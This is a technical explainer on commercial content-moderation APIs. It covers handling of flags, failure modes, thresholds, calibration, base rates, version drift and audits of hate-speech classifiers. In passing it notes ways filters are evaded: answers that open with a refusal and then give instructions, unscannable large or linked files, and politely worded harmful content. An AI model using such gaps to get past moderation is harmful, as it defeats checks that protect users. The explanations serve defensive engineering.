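| OpenAI, scores with the answer | No | None until the program acts | Scores arrive after the full answer | Arguments and results, but not names, descriptions or schemas |
| Azure filter | Yes | Blocks, unless set only to annotate | Checked in chunks before display | Only for agents, in preview |
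| Bedrock guardrail (Converse API) | No, unless an administrator enforces one | Blocks or masks | Checked in chunks before display | Not examined |

### What the program does with a flag

Suppose the charity's program checks the letter before sending it and the service flags it as threatening harassment. Blocking the letter stops the threat but leaves the tenant without the reply he needs. The program could instead ask the model for a version without the threat and check that version too. It could also show the tenant a warning and let him edit the draft, which would suit borderline letters better than serious threats, since an angry tenant may ignore the warning and send the letter anyway. A person could read both letters and judge whether the reply is threatening or merely firm, but the tenant would have to wait. Suspending his account would make sense after repeated attempts, but one flag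 is weak evidence because many flags are wrong.

Bedrock can also mask personal details in an answer, for example by replacing a name with {NAME}. It gives the same stop reason for a masked answer as for a blocked one, so a program that checks only the stop reason could throw away a usable answer. To tell the two apart, the program has to read a detailed trace, which contains the unmasked personal information. AWS warns developers not to log the trace alongside ordinary responses.

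Flags on safe refusals need a different response. In OpenAI's sample request, the developer's program tells the model that a user has asked for instructions to make a harmful weapon, and asks for a brief refusal and a safer alternative. The model might answer: "I can't help you make a weapon that could injure people. If you enjoy building things, I can suggest a model bridge that you can make at home." This answer is safe, but the service might flag it as violent illicit advice because it mentions making a weapon and injuring people. The service might also flag the input, although it only asks for a refusal.

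If the program blocks every flagged output, the user will get an error message instead of the refusal. That matters little here, since the app could show a standard refusal of its own. It would matter much more in a conversation about self-harm, where the blocked answer might be a sympathetic message with a helpline number. A report that counts every flagged output as a harmful answer could also mislead developers, because it would include this refusal. The developer who opened the forum thread made this mistake, or at least used the same shorthand, when describing an output flag as a sign of "non-refusal".

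A better policy is to send a flagged answer, along with the user's request, to a person or a second model that can judge whether it gives instructions. Letting through every answer that begins "I can't help" would be quicker but unsafe, because a model can begin with a refusal and then give the instructions.

### When the check itself fails

When a moderation service is down or too slow, the application must either show unchecked content (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed). Azure's built-in filter fails open. The request still completes with the usual success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the filter results. If this happened once in every thousand exchanges, a chatbot with a million exchanges a month would have about 1,000 unfiltered ones.

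Google's agent platform can continue without Model Armor when the service is unavailable. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that an answer without a block signal may therefore not have been screened, and recommends logging skipped checks separately from clean results.

OpenAI's combined call can return an error in place of the scores. OpenAI's sample code stops if it finds this error, so it fails closed. A JavaScript program without this check could fail open by accident, because the error contains no flag and JavaScript treats a missing value as false. The program would then treat the answer as harmless.

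LiteLLM, a tool that routes requests to different models, is stricter about files. By default, it blocks a request if Model Armor can't scan an attachment, for instance because the file is over 4 MB. It also blocks files supplied as links, since their contents never reach the scanner, though the developer can choose to allow them. This default stops people from using unscannable files to avoid moderation, but it also blocks some ordinary large documents.

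The right choice depends on what the product does. The charity can hold back an email for a few minutes without much harm, so it should probably fail closed. For a chatbot that talks to people in crisis, silence could be harmful, so a prewritten message with a helpline number would be safer than an unchecked answer and kinder than an error message.

### How much of the conversation to check

A moderation check that receives only the latest message can't detect risks that depend on earlier messages. For example, "How many would it take?" is an ordinary question in a chat about moving boxes, but it is alarming after a user has written about overdosing on painkillers. Writer's no-code chat apps have this limitation because their guardrails evaluate only the last message.

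Sending a moderation API more of the conversation doesn't always improve its results. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, which documents a plug-in for using Model Armor with Kong's gateway software, says combining messages reduces accuracy. An old message could also keep triggering flags after the user has moved on to something harmless.

A Bedrock guardrail checks all the messages in a request unless the developer marks parts for checking. AWS suggests marking only the newest message, or leaving the developer's own instructions unmarked. In one AWS example, the guardrail checks 39 of 72 characters. Marking avoids unnecessary checks, but once the developer has marked one part, the content filters skip everything else, including anything the developer forgot to mark. AWS recommends that administrators who enforce guardrails have them check everything if they don't want to rely on developers to mark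 the right parts.

Developers could also check the newest message twice, once alone and once with the few messages before it. This requires an extra request, but it might catch the question about painkillers without submitting the whole conversation.

### Evidence on use in practice

There is little evidence on how developers use these services. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes classifier services such as OpenAI's, Azure's and Bedrock's as the most common approach in commercial products, but it makes this claim in general terms, in its review of earlier work, and gives no count. Forum posts show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. For example, one developer in the OpenAI thread had spent months screening user uploads with a general-purpose vision model instead of a moderation API.

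The defaults in other companies' software offer some indirect evidence of how developers set up moderation. Kong's plug-in for Bedrock's guardrails checks only input unless the developer changes a setting, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*. Developers who keep that default get no output check from the plug-in, though they may believe they have covered both input and output.

Researchers have also compared moderation in consumer apps and APIs, which matters to developers who try a model in its app before building on it. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT (GPT-5) and Gemini (2.5 Flash) through both the web app and the API for *Dual Standards* (2026). Two of the researchers together judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, and two language models judged the same pairs. The table shows the number of statements for which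 each judge found the app's or the API's answer more moderated.

| Judge | Gemini: app | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: app | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps are consistently more restrictive than the APIs. All three judges lean that way, but they disagree greatly about the size of the difference, and the human raters' gap of two statements per model could easily be due to chance. A separate classifier, which rated each answer individually, found the opposite for Gemini, labelling 89% of the API's answers as moderated and 78% of the app's. The judges also had to decide whether a cautious answer counted as moderated, so the results describe each product's overall behaviour rather than the effect of a particular filter.

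Answer length also differed between the app and the API. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long in the app, while Gemini's were about a third longer through the API. These models are no longer current, but developers should still run their tests through the API, with their own instructions and filter settings in place, because results from the consumer app may not carry over.

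## Thresholds, error rates and rare harms

To act on a moderation score, a program needs a threshold, the score at or above which it treats content as harmful. Sometimes the provider sets it. In the war-film example, OpenAI flagged the frame for violence at 0.86 but not for graphic violence at 0.38, and it doesn't publish the threshold for either category. A developer who relies on the flags therefore accepts a trade-off between misses and false alarms without knowing what it is. A primary school's homework helper and a horror-fiction app are subject to the same thresholds, although the school would probably accept many more false alarms to avoid a miss.

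### What the scores measure

The main providers report their results in different forms.

| Service | Example result | What it measures | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Violence: 0.86 | Confidence that the content belongs in the category | Unpublished cut-off for each flag |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Violence: 4 | Severity of the consequences of showing the content | None in the standalone API; usually medium (4) in filters on hosted models |
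| Google SafeSearch | Violence: LIKELY | Likelihood, in five steps | None |
| Amazon Rekognition | Violence: 86 | Confidence that the label is correct | Leaves out labels below 50 |

Raising OpenAI's threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 lets through content that the classifier flags with less confidence, which may include something extreme. On Azure, a change from 2 to 4 lets through content rated mild. Azure's score doesn't measure certainty, so a real threat and a misclassified joke can both score 6.

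Azure's defaults also vary with how a customer runs a model. Microsoft lists medium as the default for image generators in its Azure OpenAI service. The default is low, which blocks more, for image models that customers deploy as "serverless" APIs, without managing any machines. Moving an image generator between the two could change how many images the filter blocks, even if the developer changes no settings.

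Google's SafeSearch returns a likelihood rating for each category instead of a numeric score. Robinson (2016), in *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API*, explains that the model computes a score from 0 to 1 and converts it into one of five ratings. She suggests removing only VERY_LIKELY images if the app needs to avoid false alarms, and reviewing everything rated POSSIBLE or above if it needs to avoid misses. The ratings are simple to use, but they give the developer only four thresholds to choose from, since flagging VERY_UNLIKELY and above would flag every image.

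According to AWS's *ModerationLabel*, Rekognition returns only labels with a confidence of at least 50% unless the developer sets a different minimum. An empty response could therefore mean that Rekognition detected nothing or that it detected violence with 49% confidence. Anyone who wants to test a lower threshold has to lower the minimum first.

### Good ranking with low recall

Researchers often compare classifiers by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how recall and the false-positive rate rise as the threshold falls. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every harmful item scores above every harmless one.

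A service might give five harmful pictures scores of 0.72, 0.31, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06, and five harmless ones scores of 0.09, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. The harmful picture scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless picture, so the AUC-ROC is 0.96, which is excellent. But with a threshold of 0.5, the service catches only one of the five harmful pictures. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch four, still without a false alarm.

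AUC-ROC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the service divided every score by ten, the AUC-ROC would still be 0.96, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested moderation tools on AI-generated images and found high precision but low recall, so most of the tools' flags were right but they missed a lot of harmful images. Thresholds set too high could produce this pattern, but so could a classifier that doesn't recognise some kinds of harm.

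AUC-ROC also averages over thresholds that no product would use. If an app can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless items, its developer needs to know the recall at that rate, which may differ widely between two services with the same AUC-ROC. OpenAI's developer sheet gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, but not the recall at a given false-alarm rate, or the precision or recall of the flags that the service returns.

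### Why most flags for a rare harm are wrong

If a chatbot produces one million answers and 0.1% are harmful, an output check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful answers and miss 100. It will also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless answers. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each flag would need about 91 hours to review them all, including 83 hours on harmless answers.

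The table compares this with the same check on traffic in which 10% of answers are harmful.

| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Caught | 900 | 90,000 |
| Missed | 100 | 10,000 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Precision | 8% | 91% |

The check is equally good in both columns. Precision differs because it depends on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

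This is why precision on a test set doesn't carry over to live traffic. Testers need plenty of harmful items to measure recall, so their test sets often contain a much higher share of them than a real product would see. On a test set that was half harmful, this check would have a precision of 99%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even though eleven of every twelve flags in a customer's live traffic would be wrong.

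Some harms are even rarer. Self-harm made up 0.04% of the prompts that OpenAI sampled for its 2022 paper, and at that base rate the same check would have a precision of about 3.5%. Even at a base rate of 0.1%, a classifier with the same recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, rather than 1%, for half its flags to be correct.

Checking for many harms at once also adds false alarms. If each of OpenAI's thirteen categories wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, a program that blocked any flagged text could block up to 1.3% of harmless texts. The figure would be lower if some texts were wrongly flagged in several categories.

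Recall and the false-positive rate carry over to a new product better than precision does, because recall is measured only on harmful items and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. A developer can put both into the formula with an estimate of the product's own base rate. But both still depend on what the items are like. A false-positive rate measured on cooking questions would be far below the rate for an app that helps people write crime novels.

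### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A threshold with low precision may still be the right one, because one missed threat may do more damage than dozens of unnecessary reviews. If a score is a true probability of harm, the developer can work out the best threshold from how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm.

Call the probability p, the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN. Flagging an item is a mistake only if the item is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of doing that is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good a choice when:

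(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the rule:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the program should flag an item even if it is almost 98% likely to be harmless. With Rekognition, the developer would have to lower the minimum confidence from 50 to 2, because the service would otherwise leave out most of the labels they need.

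By the same rule, a threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.95 is right only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Nobody can measure exactly how much harm comes from missing a message from a suicidal user. But a developer who leaves the self-harm threshold at 0.5 in effect treats that miss as no worse than an unnecessary review, which few people would defend.

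How much an error matters depends on what the program does with a flag. A review takes perhaps half a minute, while a wrongful suspension can lose a customer, so an app could reasonably send items to reviewers at a score of 0.02 and suspend accounts only at 0.95. It also depends on the audience, and Microsoft suggests that a children's game might use a lower severity threshold than a game for adults. Errors also matter more for some harms than for others, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each category. OpenAI's scores don't measure severity, but a developer can partly make up for this by using a lower threshold for graphic violence than for violence in general.

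### When a score is a probability

The cost rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that, for example, 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can rank items perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open-weight guard models, language models trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The study grouped each model's predictions by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. For example, if a model makes 80 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and makes 20 with 65% confidence and gets 65% right, the gaps are 10 points and 0, and the expected calibration error is 8%.

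Liu and colleagues describe calibration as poor when the error exceeds 10%, and every model they tested averaged more than that. The lowest average errors were 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for answers. The models tended to be overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Even models that classified well could be poorly calibrated. On prompts designed to get around safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

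These models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also left out commercial APIs because they couldn't simply read the scores as probabilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about OpenAI's and Amazon's services. OpenAI says its scores now track probability more closely. AWS describes Rekognition's confidence as certainty that the label is correct, but its reference page has no data showing that nine in ten labels with a confidence of 90 are right.

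Scores that are well calibrated on one product's traffic can be misleading on another's. If a provider calibrated its scores on content that was 10% harmful, and a developer used them on traffic that was 0.1% harmful, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of only about 0.9%, assuming that the harmful items were similar in both places and the harmless ones were too. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would then be a score of about 0.69 instead of 0.02. A developer who used 0.02 would send reviewers many items that weren't worth reviewing.

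The remedy is to recalibrate on the product's own content. People label a sample of items from each range of scores, and the developer uses the share that are harmful as the probability for that range. If 20% of the items that score between 0.6 and 0.7 are harmful, the program should treat a score of 0.65 as a 20% probability of harm. This also works for Google's words and Azure's levels. If 3% of an app's sampled pictures marked POSSIBLE for violence are harmful, the program should flag all pictures with that mark under the 50-to-1 rule, because 3% is above the rule's 2% threshold.

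### Measuring recall on a product's own content

A developer can measure precision by labelling the items an API flags, but not recall, because the harmful items the API missed are among those nobody looked at. To measure recall, the developer has to find harmful content some other way.

The simplest way to measure recall on rare harms is to build a test set from answers that users have reported and answers that staff have deliberately provoked. Reports alone would skew the set, since a user who asked for instructions for a crime is unlikely to complain about getting them. People should label the items according to the product's own policy before they see the API's scores. If the developer also needs to choose a threshold, it is better to do so on one part of the set and measure recall on the rest, because a threshold tends to look best on the items used to pick it.

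A perfect result on a small test set is weak evidence of a low miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n harmful items is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Even if all of the 50 items that Microsoft suggests per category were harmful and the service caught every one, its miss rate could be as high as 6%. If only 25 were harmful, the upper limit would be about 12%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 harmful items with no misses, and a single miss would raise it to about 1.6%. Similarly, showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless items with no flags, though harmless items are much easier to collect. These figures hold only if the items are independent, and 300 rewordings of the same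 threat are far from independent.

A test set also can't reveal harms that nobody thought to include, so live traffic is worth sampling as well. In the example with a million answers, reviewers might label 500 of the 10,890 flagged answers and find 41 harmful ones, so the check caught an estimated 893 in all. They might then label 10,000 of the unflagged answers and find one harmful one, so the check missed an estimated 99. The estimated recall is 90%, but it depends largely on that single missed answer. Allowing for chance in that one count alone, the true recall could be from about 62% to nearly 100%.

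Labelling more unflagged answers at random would narrow the range slowly. It is usually more efficient to label a larger share of the answers that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because a classifier that can't detect a kind of harm will score it near zero.

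### When the provider changes the model

A new model can rank content better than the old one and still perform worse at a developer's existing threshold. If it scores harmful items lower than the old model did, recall at that threshold falls, and if it scores harmless items higher, false alarms rise.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) shows how much Perspective's scores can change over time. In one dataset, about 25,000 passages originally scored 0.75 or above, but only about 5,000 of them did in February 2023. A site that used 0.75 as its threshold would have flagged a fifth as many of these passages without having changed anything. The new scores may well have been more accurate, but 0.75 no longer marked the same level of toxicity.

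Coarser results don't necessarily prevent this. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1 API*, Google intends its five likelihood steps to give "highly stable results across model upgrades". HUMAN Protocol's *Google Cloud Vision Evaluation* (2026), a guest post on the company's blog, describes a test that ran the same 552 images through SafeSearch in February 2025 and February 2026. An image counted as flagged if any category came back as POSSIBLE or higher. The first run produced 17 flags, 15 of them wrong, and the second produced 436, all but one wrong. Most of the new false alarms were harmless pictures of mice that SafeSearch now rated as possibly racy.

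Google had replaced the SafeSearch model between the two runs. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* announced in December 2024 that the new model would become the default after 90 days. The change of model is a likely explanation for the increase in false alarms, though the post doesn't establish it. The test included only three harmful images, so it provides little evidence about recall. Most of the images were of mice, so the results may exaggerate the problem for other apps. Ignoring the racy category would have removed most of the false alarms, but at least 69 would have remained, compared with 15 a year earlier.

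An upgrade can also change the labels. When Amazon moved Rekognition from version 6.1 to version 7, it split the top-level label "Suggestive" into two labels with new names, as AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* explains. A program that blocked pictures labelled "Suggestive" would have stopped blocking them, whatever its threshold.

Pinning a version (calling a fixed model by name) gives the developer time to test a new model before switching, but the provider still decides when to retire the old one. Google let customers keep the old SafeSearch model for 90 days after the new one became the default. Amazon moved video customers to the new Rekognition model automatically from 13 May 2024, and those who asked for an extension could stay on the old one until 10 June.

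A pinned classifier can also become less accurate as the content changes. Users invent new slang, and Microsoft warns that its service may be slow to detect new kinds of harmful content. A developer might also replace the chatbot's model, which changes the style of the text being checked. Liu and colleagues found that the calibration error of one classifier, Llama Guard, was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from another model, Solar.

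A fixed set of labelled items helps in all these cases. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend one for research benchmarks, and it would work just as well for a product. The developer runs the set through the service regularly and whenever either model changes, and resets the threshold if recall or the false-positive rate has changed. Adding new examples from time to time keeps the set in line with what users write. Monitoring the daily share of items flagged also helps, because a jump like the one from 3% to 79% in the SafeSearch test would be obvious within a day.

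## Hateful and abusive text: missed cases and false alarms

Hate is difficult for a classifier to detect because the same word can insult a group, describe it or express pride in belonging to it, and because some attacks contain no such word. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured how often five commercial services misclassify text: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, the text moderation in Google's Natural Language service, and Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service that can also score toxicity.

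The researchers sent about five million queries, all in English, between March and August 2024. In three separate experiments, they measured error rates on labelled texts, changed the group named in a sentence, and looked for the words that caused the errors.

### Error rates on four datasets

The texts came from four public datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, and HateXplain contains short social media posts. The hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on posts that imply stereotypes. ToxiGen is partly machine-written and focuses on hate without slurs. The first figure in each table cell is the share of hateful texts the service missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts it flagged.

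| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 54% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |

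The miss rate given here for OpenAI on ToxiGen differs from the paper's figure of 33.2%. The paper also reports that half the texts were hateful, that 70.3% of OpenAI's verdicts were correct and that it flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts. If those numbers are right, the miss rate must be about 54%.

No service did well on all four datasets. Amazon had the lowest overall error on Civil Comments and SBIC, but it flagged 44% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Perspective's results depended heavily on the dataset. Jigsaw reports an AUC-ROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. The audit found 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw also published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three.

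Google's service missed the least hate but flagged at least half the harmless texts in three of the datasets. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half harmless, it flagged 385. This may be partly because the researchers used the highest score among a service's relevant categories, and the categories they list for Google include health, politics, and religion and belief. If those counted, a harmless sentence about a synagogue could be classified as hate just because it was about religion. A developer who blocks anything Google scores highly in any category would have the same problem.

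### Results by group

Hartmann and colleagues also compared results for eight groups. For each group, they mixed texts about that group with an equal number of texts from the whole dataset and calculated the AUC-ROC on the mixture. The table shows the results on ToxiGen. An AUC-ROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Group | Amazon | OpenAI | Perspective | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
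| Women | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Asian people | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Black people | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Latino people | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Muslims | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Jewish people | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Disabled people | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

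OpenAI's results were the most even across the groups discussed. Microsoft's service did no better than guessing on texts about LGBTQIA+ people, and Google's did worse than guessing on texts about disabled people.

The paper names LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people as the groups that the services moderate least accurately, but its tables only partly support this. OpenAI's best result on ToxiGen was for disabled people. Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective had their lowest results on Civil Comments for LGBTQIA+ people, but Amazon, OpenAI and Google had their highest results on HateXplain for the same group. Some samples were also small, such as the 202 ToxiGen sentences about women. A developer can't conclude from these figures that a service will always protect one group worse than another.

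### Changing only the group

Differences between groups can also arise because the texts about one group are harder to classify. The second experiment avoids this by changing only the word for the group in each sentence. If the service bases its score on what the sentence says about people, the score should stay nearly the same.

In the paper's example, "Being Jewish is fun" scores 0.40 on average across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scores 0.36. The researchers subtract the minority group's score from the dominant group's, which gives −0.04. A negative result means the services rate the sentence as more hateful when it names the minority. The researchers made this comparison with 34 pairs of words, in 25,738 pairs of very short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts.

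Every service gave higher scores to sentences about LGBTQIA+ people than to the same sentences about straight people. The average difference for "gay" was 0.24, enough to change many verdicts. At a threshold of 0.5, a harmless sentence that scored 0.30 with "straight" would pass, but with "gay" it would score 0.54 and be flagged. Amazon's service had large differences for Muslims and Jews in harmless sentences, though not in hateful ones. Sentences about Latino people mostly scored lower than those about white people. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

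Some of the pairs are poor matches. The researchers replaced "Arabic" with "Christian", which changes more than the religion, and "straight" has many meanings unrelated to people. The experiment has no usable result for disabled people, because the templates don't mention them and only 31 of the real posts do.

### Harmless speech that the services flag

In the third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues hid words in misclassified sentences to estimate how much each had contributed to the score. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" were among the largest contributors to OpenAI's false alarms on ToxiGen. The likely cause is the training data. In HateXplain, for example, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity words from the swapping test were labelled as hate. OpenAI tried to correct this with its synthetic "black blanket" sentences, but it still warns in its developer sheet that its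 models may be biased towards certain demographic attributes.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example of a false alarm: "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." In the paper's test, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. The problem disappeared with the thresholds from an earlier study, so a badly chosen threshold can make this bias much worse.

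For *Lost in Moderation*, two researchers also read a sample of 928 false alarms and sorted them by type. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15% to 27% of each service's false alarms, except Perspective's, where they made up 6%. Descriptions of hateful views or events that didn't endorse them made up 9% to 35%, and counter-speech, which opposes hate and often quotes it, made up 6% to 9%. If a chatbot user pastes in a racist comment and asks for help answering it, a moderation filter could therefore block both the request and the answer.

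Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, made up 10% of OpenAI's false alarms, 6% of Amazon's and 4% of Microsoft's. The researchers found none among Google's or Perspective's, but the sample may have contained few reclaimed slurs, so those two services may still wrongly flag them. Other harmless uses of slurs made up 23% of Perspective's false alarms.

The readers also disagreed with some of the original labels. They considered 10% of OpenAI's supposed false alarms and 13% of Perspective's to be hateful. In a separate sample of 1,086 missed texts, they judged between 7% and 12% to be harmless, depending on the service. The error rates in the first table are therefore probably somewhat too high.

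### Hate without hateful words

Implicit hate relies on stereotypes, irony or insinuation instead of slurs and threats. A mild example is "Funny how bicycles started disappearing the week that family from abroad moved in." The sentence implies that foreigners are thieves, but every word in it is harmless.

All five services missed a lot of such text. On ToxiGen, only Google's caught more than half the hateful sentences, but it also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. In the word-hiding experiment, pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" seemed to lower scores. Unfamiliar names for a group also caused misses. When the researchers sorted the missed texts, 8% to 15% referred to the target in a way the service apparently didn't recognise.

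A lower threshold would help with some of the APIs. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's AUC-ROC was 0.87 and Perspective's was 0.83, so both ranked the sentences fairly well, but they scored many hateful ones too low to trigger a flag. Microsoft's was only 0.67, so a lower threshold would have added many more false alarms for each additional hateful sentence caught.

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested how well models detect hostility as it becomes harder to see. They had a language model rewrite 4,745 openly or recognisably hateful posts as reasonable-sounding arguments with the same hostile conclusions. They then made two subtler versions, one with a coded reference to the targeted group and one that hid the hostility behind disclaimers and hints. The table shows the average share that twelve classifiers and language models recognised as hate, with the results for GPT-5 mini and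 three open safety classifiers.

| Version of the post | All twelve models | GPT-5 mini | Safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 92% | 70% |
| Reasonable-sounding argument | 44% | 70% | 35% |
| Coded reference to the group | 33% | 49% | 38% |
| Disclaimers and hints | 21% | 50% | 18% |

None of the twelve was a commercial moderation API, so this is only indirect evidence about those services. It does suggest that switching to a general-purpose language model would help without solving the problem. (Polite wording can disguise dangerous instructions in a similar way.)

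When three people checked a sample of the subtlest posts, the majority saw a hostile message in only 64% of them, so some of the "misses" in these figures were reasonable verdicts. But the figures also leave out false alarms, because the main test contained no harmless texts.

Su and colleagues also added the unstated step in each argument to the prompt. One small model, Qwen3-4B, then recognised 92% of the subtlest posts, up from 23%. They conclude that models can recognise hate but fail to work out what a post implies. That is plausible, but the added step often states the accusation openly, so adding it also made the posts much easier to recognise.

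### When equal treatment is misleading

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) studied the fairness of four closed classifiers, which outsiders can query but not inspect: OpenAI's text-moderation-007, Perspective, Google's Natural Language service and a text classifier from Clarifai. They used comments from Jigsaw's data that mentioned gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, plus 1,147 Reddit comments that they labelled as politically left or right.

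Their main measure, demographic parity, compares how often a service flags comments about two sets of people:

gap = | share flagged for minority groups − share flagged for the majority group |

All four services had their largest gaps on sexual orientation, which agrees with the word-swapping test. OpenAI's gap was 0.132, about what a service would have if it flagged 30% of comments about gay, bisexual and other minority orientations and 17% of comments about heterosexual people. Its gaps for gender, ethnicity and disability were 0.074, 0.051 and 0.033.

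Achara and Chhabra conclude that OpenAI's service was the least fair of the four and Google's the fairest. This seems to contradict *Lost in Moderation*, where OpenAI's service had the least bias and Google's made extreme errors for some groups. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies measured bias. Achara and Chhabra's measure, demographic parity, ignores whether a comment is hateful, so a service that flagged comments at random, or flagged all of them, would have almost no gap between groups. Google's service flagged a much larger share of comments than the others, which leaves less room for a gap. If the comments about gay people in the data were more often abusive, even an accurate service would have a gap.

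The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the comparison only on comments that another classifier had rated as negative towards the group. OpenAI's gaps were still the largest. But a negative comment isn't necessarily hateful, so the swapping test remains better evidence about identity words.

In comments about both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's gender gap fell from 0.074 to 0.035, but its ethnicity gap doubled to 0.104. A developer who checks one attribute at a time could miss these changes. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective's results fairer and Google's less fair.

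In a separate robustness test, paraphrasing comments with a language model changed the results of all four services, most of all OpenAI's, by 20% to 32% depending on the dataset.

### Languages other than English

When OpenAI introduced omni-moderation in 2024, it reported an average improvement of 42% over the old model in an internal test of forty languages. OpenAI also said the new model performed better in ten languages, including Spanish, German and Chinese, than the old model did in English.

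The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). These numbers partly reflect how poor the old model was. If they refer to AUPRC, the measure in OpenAI's chart, the old model can't have scored more than about 0.16 in Telugu, because a perfect score is 1. Even after a large relative gain, the new model could score well below its English results. OpenAI published neither the test data nor the rate of misses and false alarms in each language.

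Independent results for the current model are much less encouraging. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) used posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo by fans of otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women.

| Service or model | Weibo recall | Weibo precision | Reddit recall | Reddit precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 12% | 41% | 6% | 17% |
| Perspective | 58% | 37% | 39% | 25% |
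| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 80% | 84% | 57% | 74% |

OpenAI's service caught about one toxic post in eight on Weibo. It did even worse on Reddit, where most discussion is in English, so language probably isn't the main reason. The test counted toxicity between fans, while OpenAI's categories cover narrower harms such as hate and harassment. Much of the abuse may also have depended on slang about games and characters, so the results are as much a reason for caution with unfamiliar communities as with Chinese. The researchers used OpenAI's own flags, and a lower threshold might have caught more.

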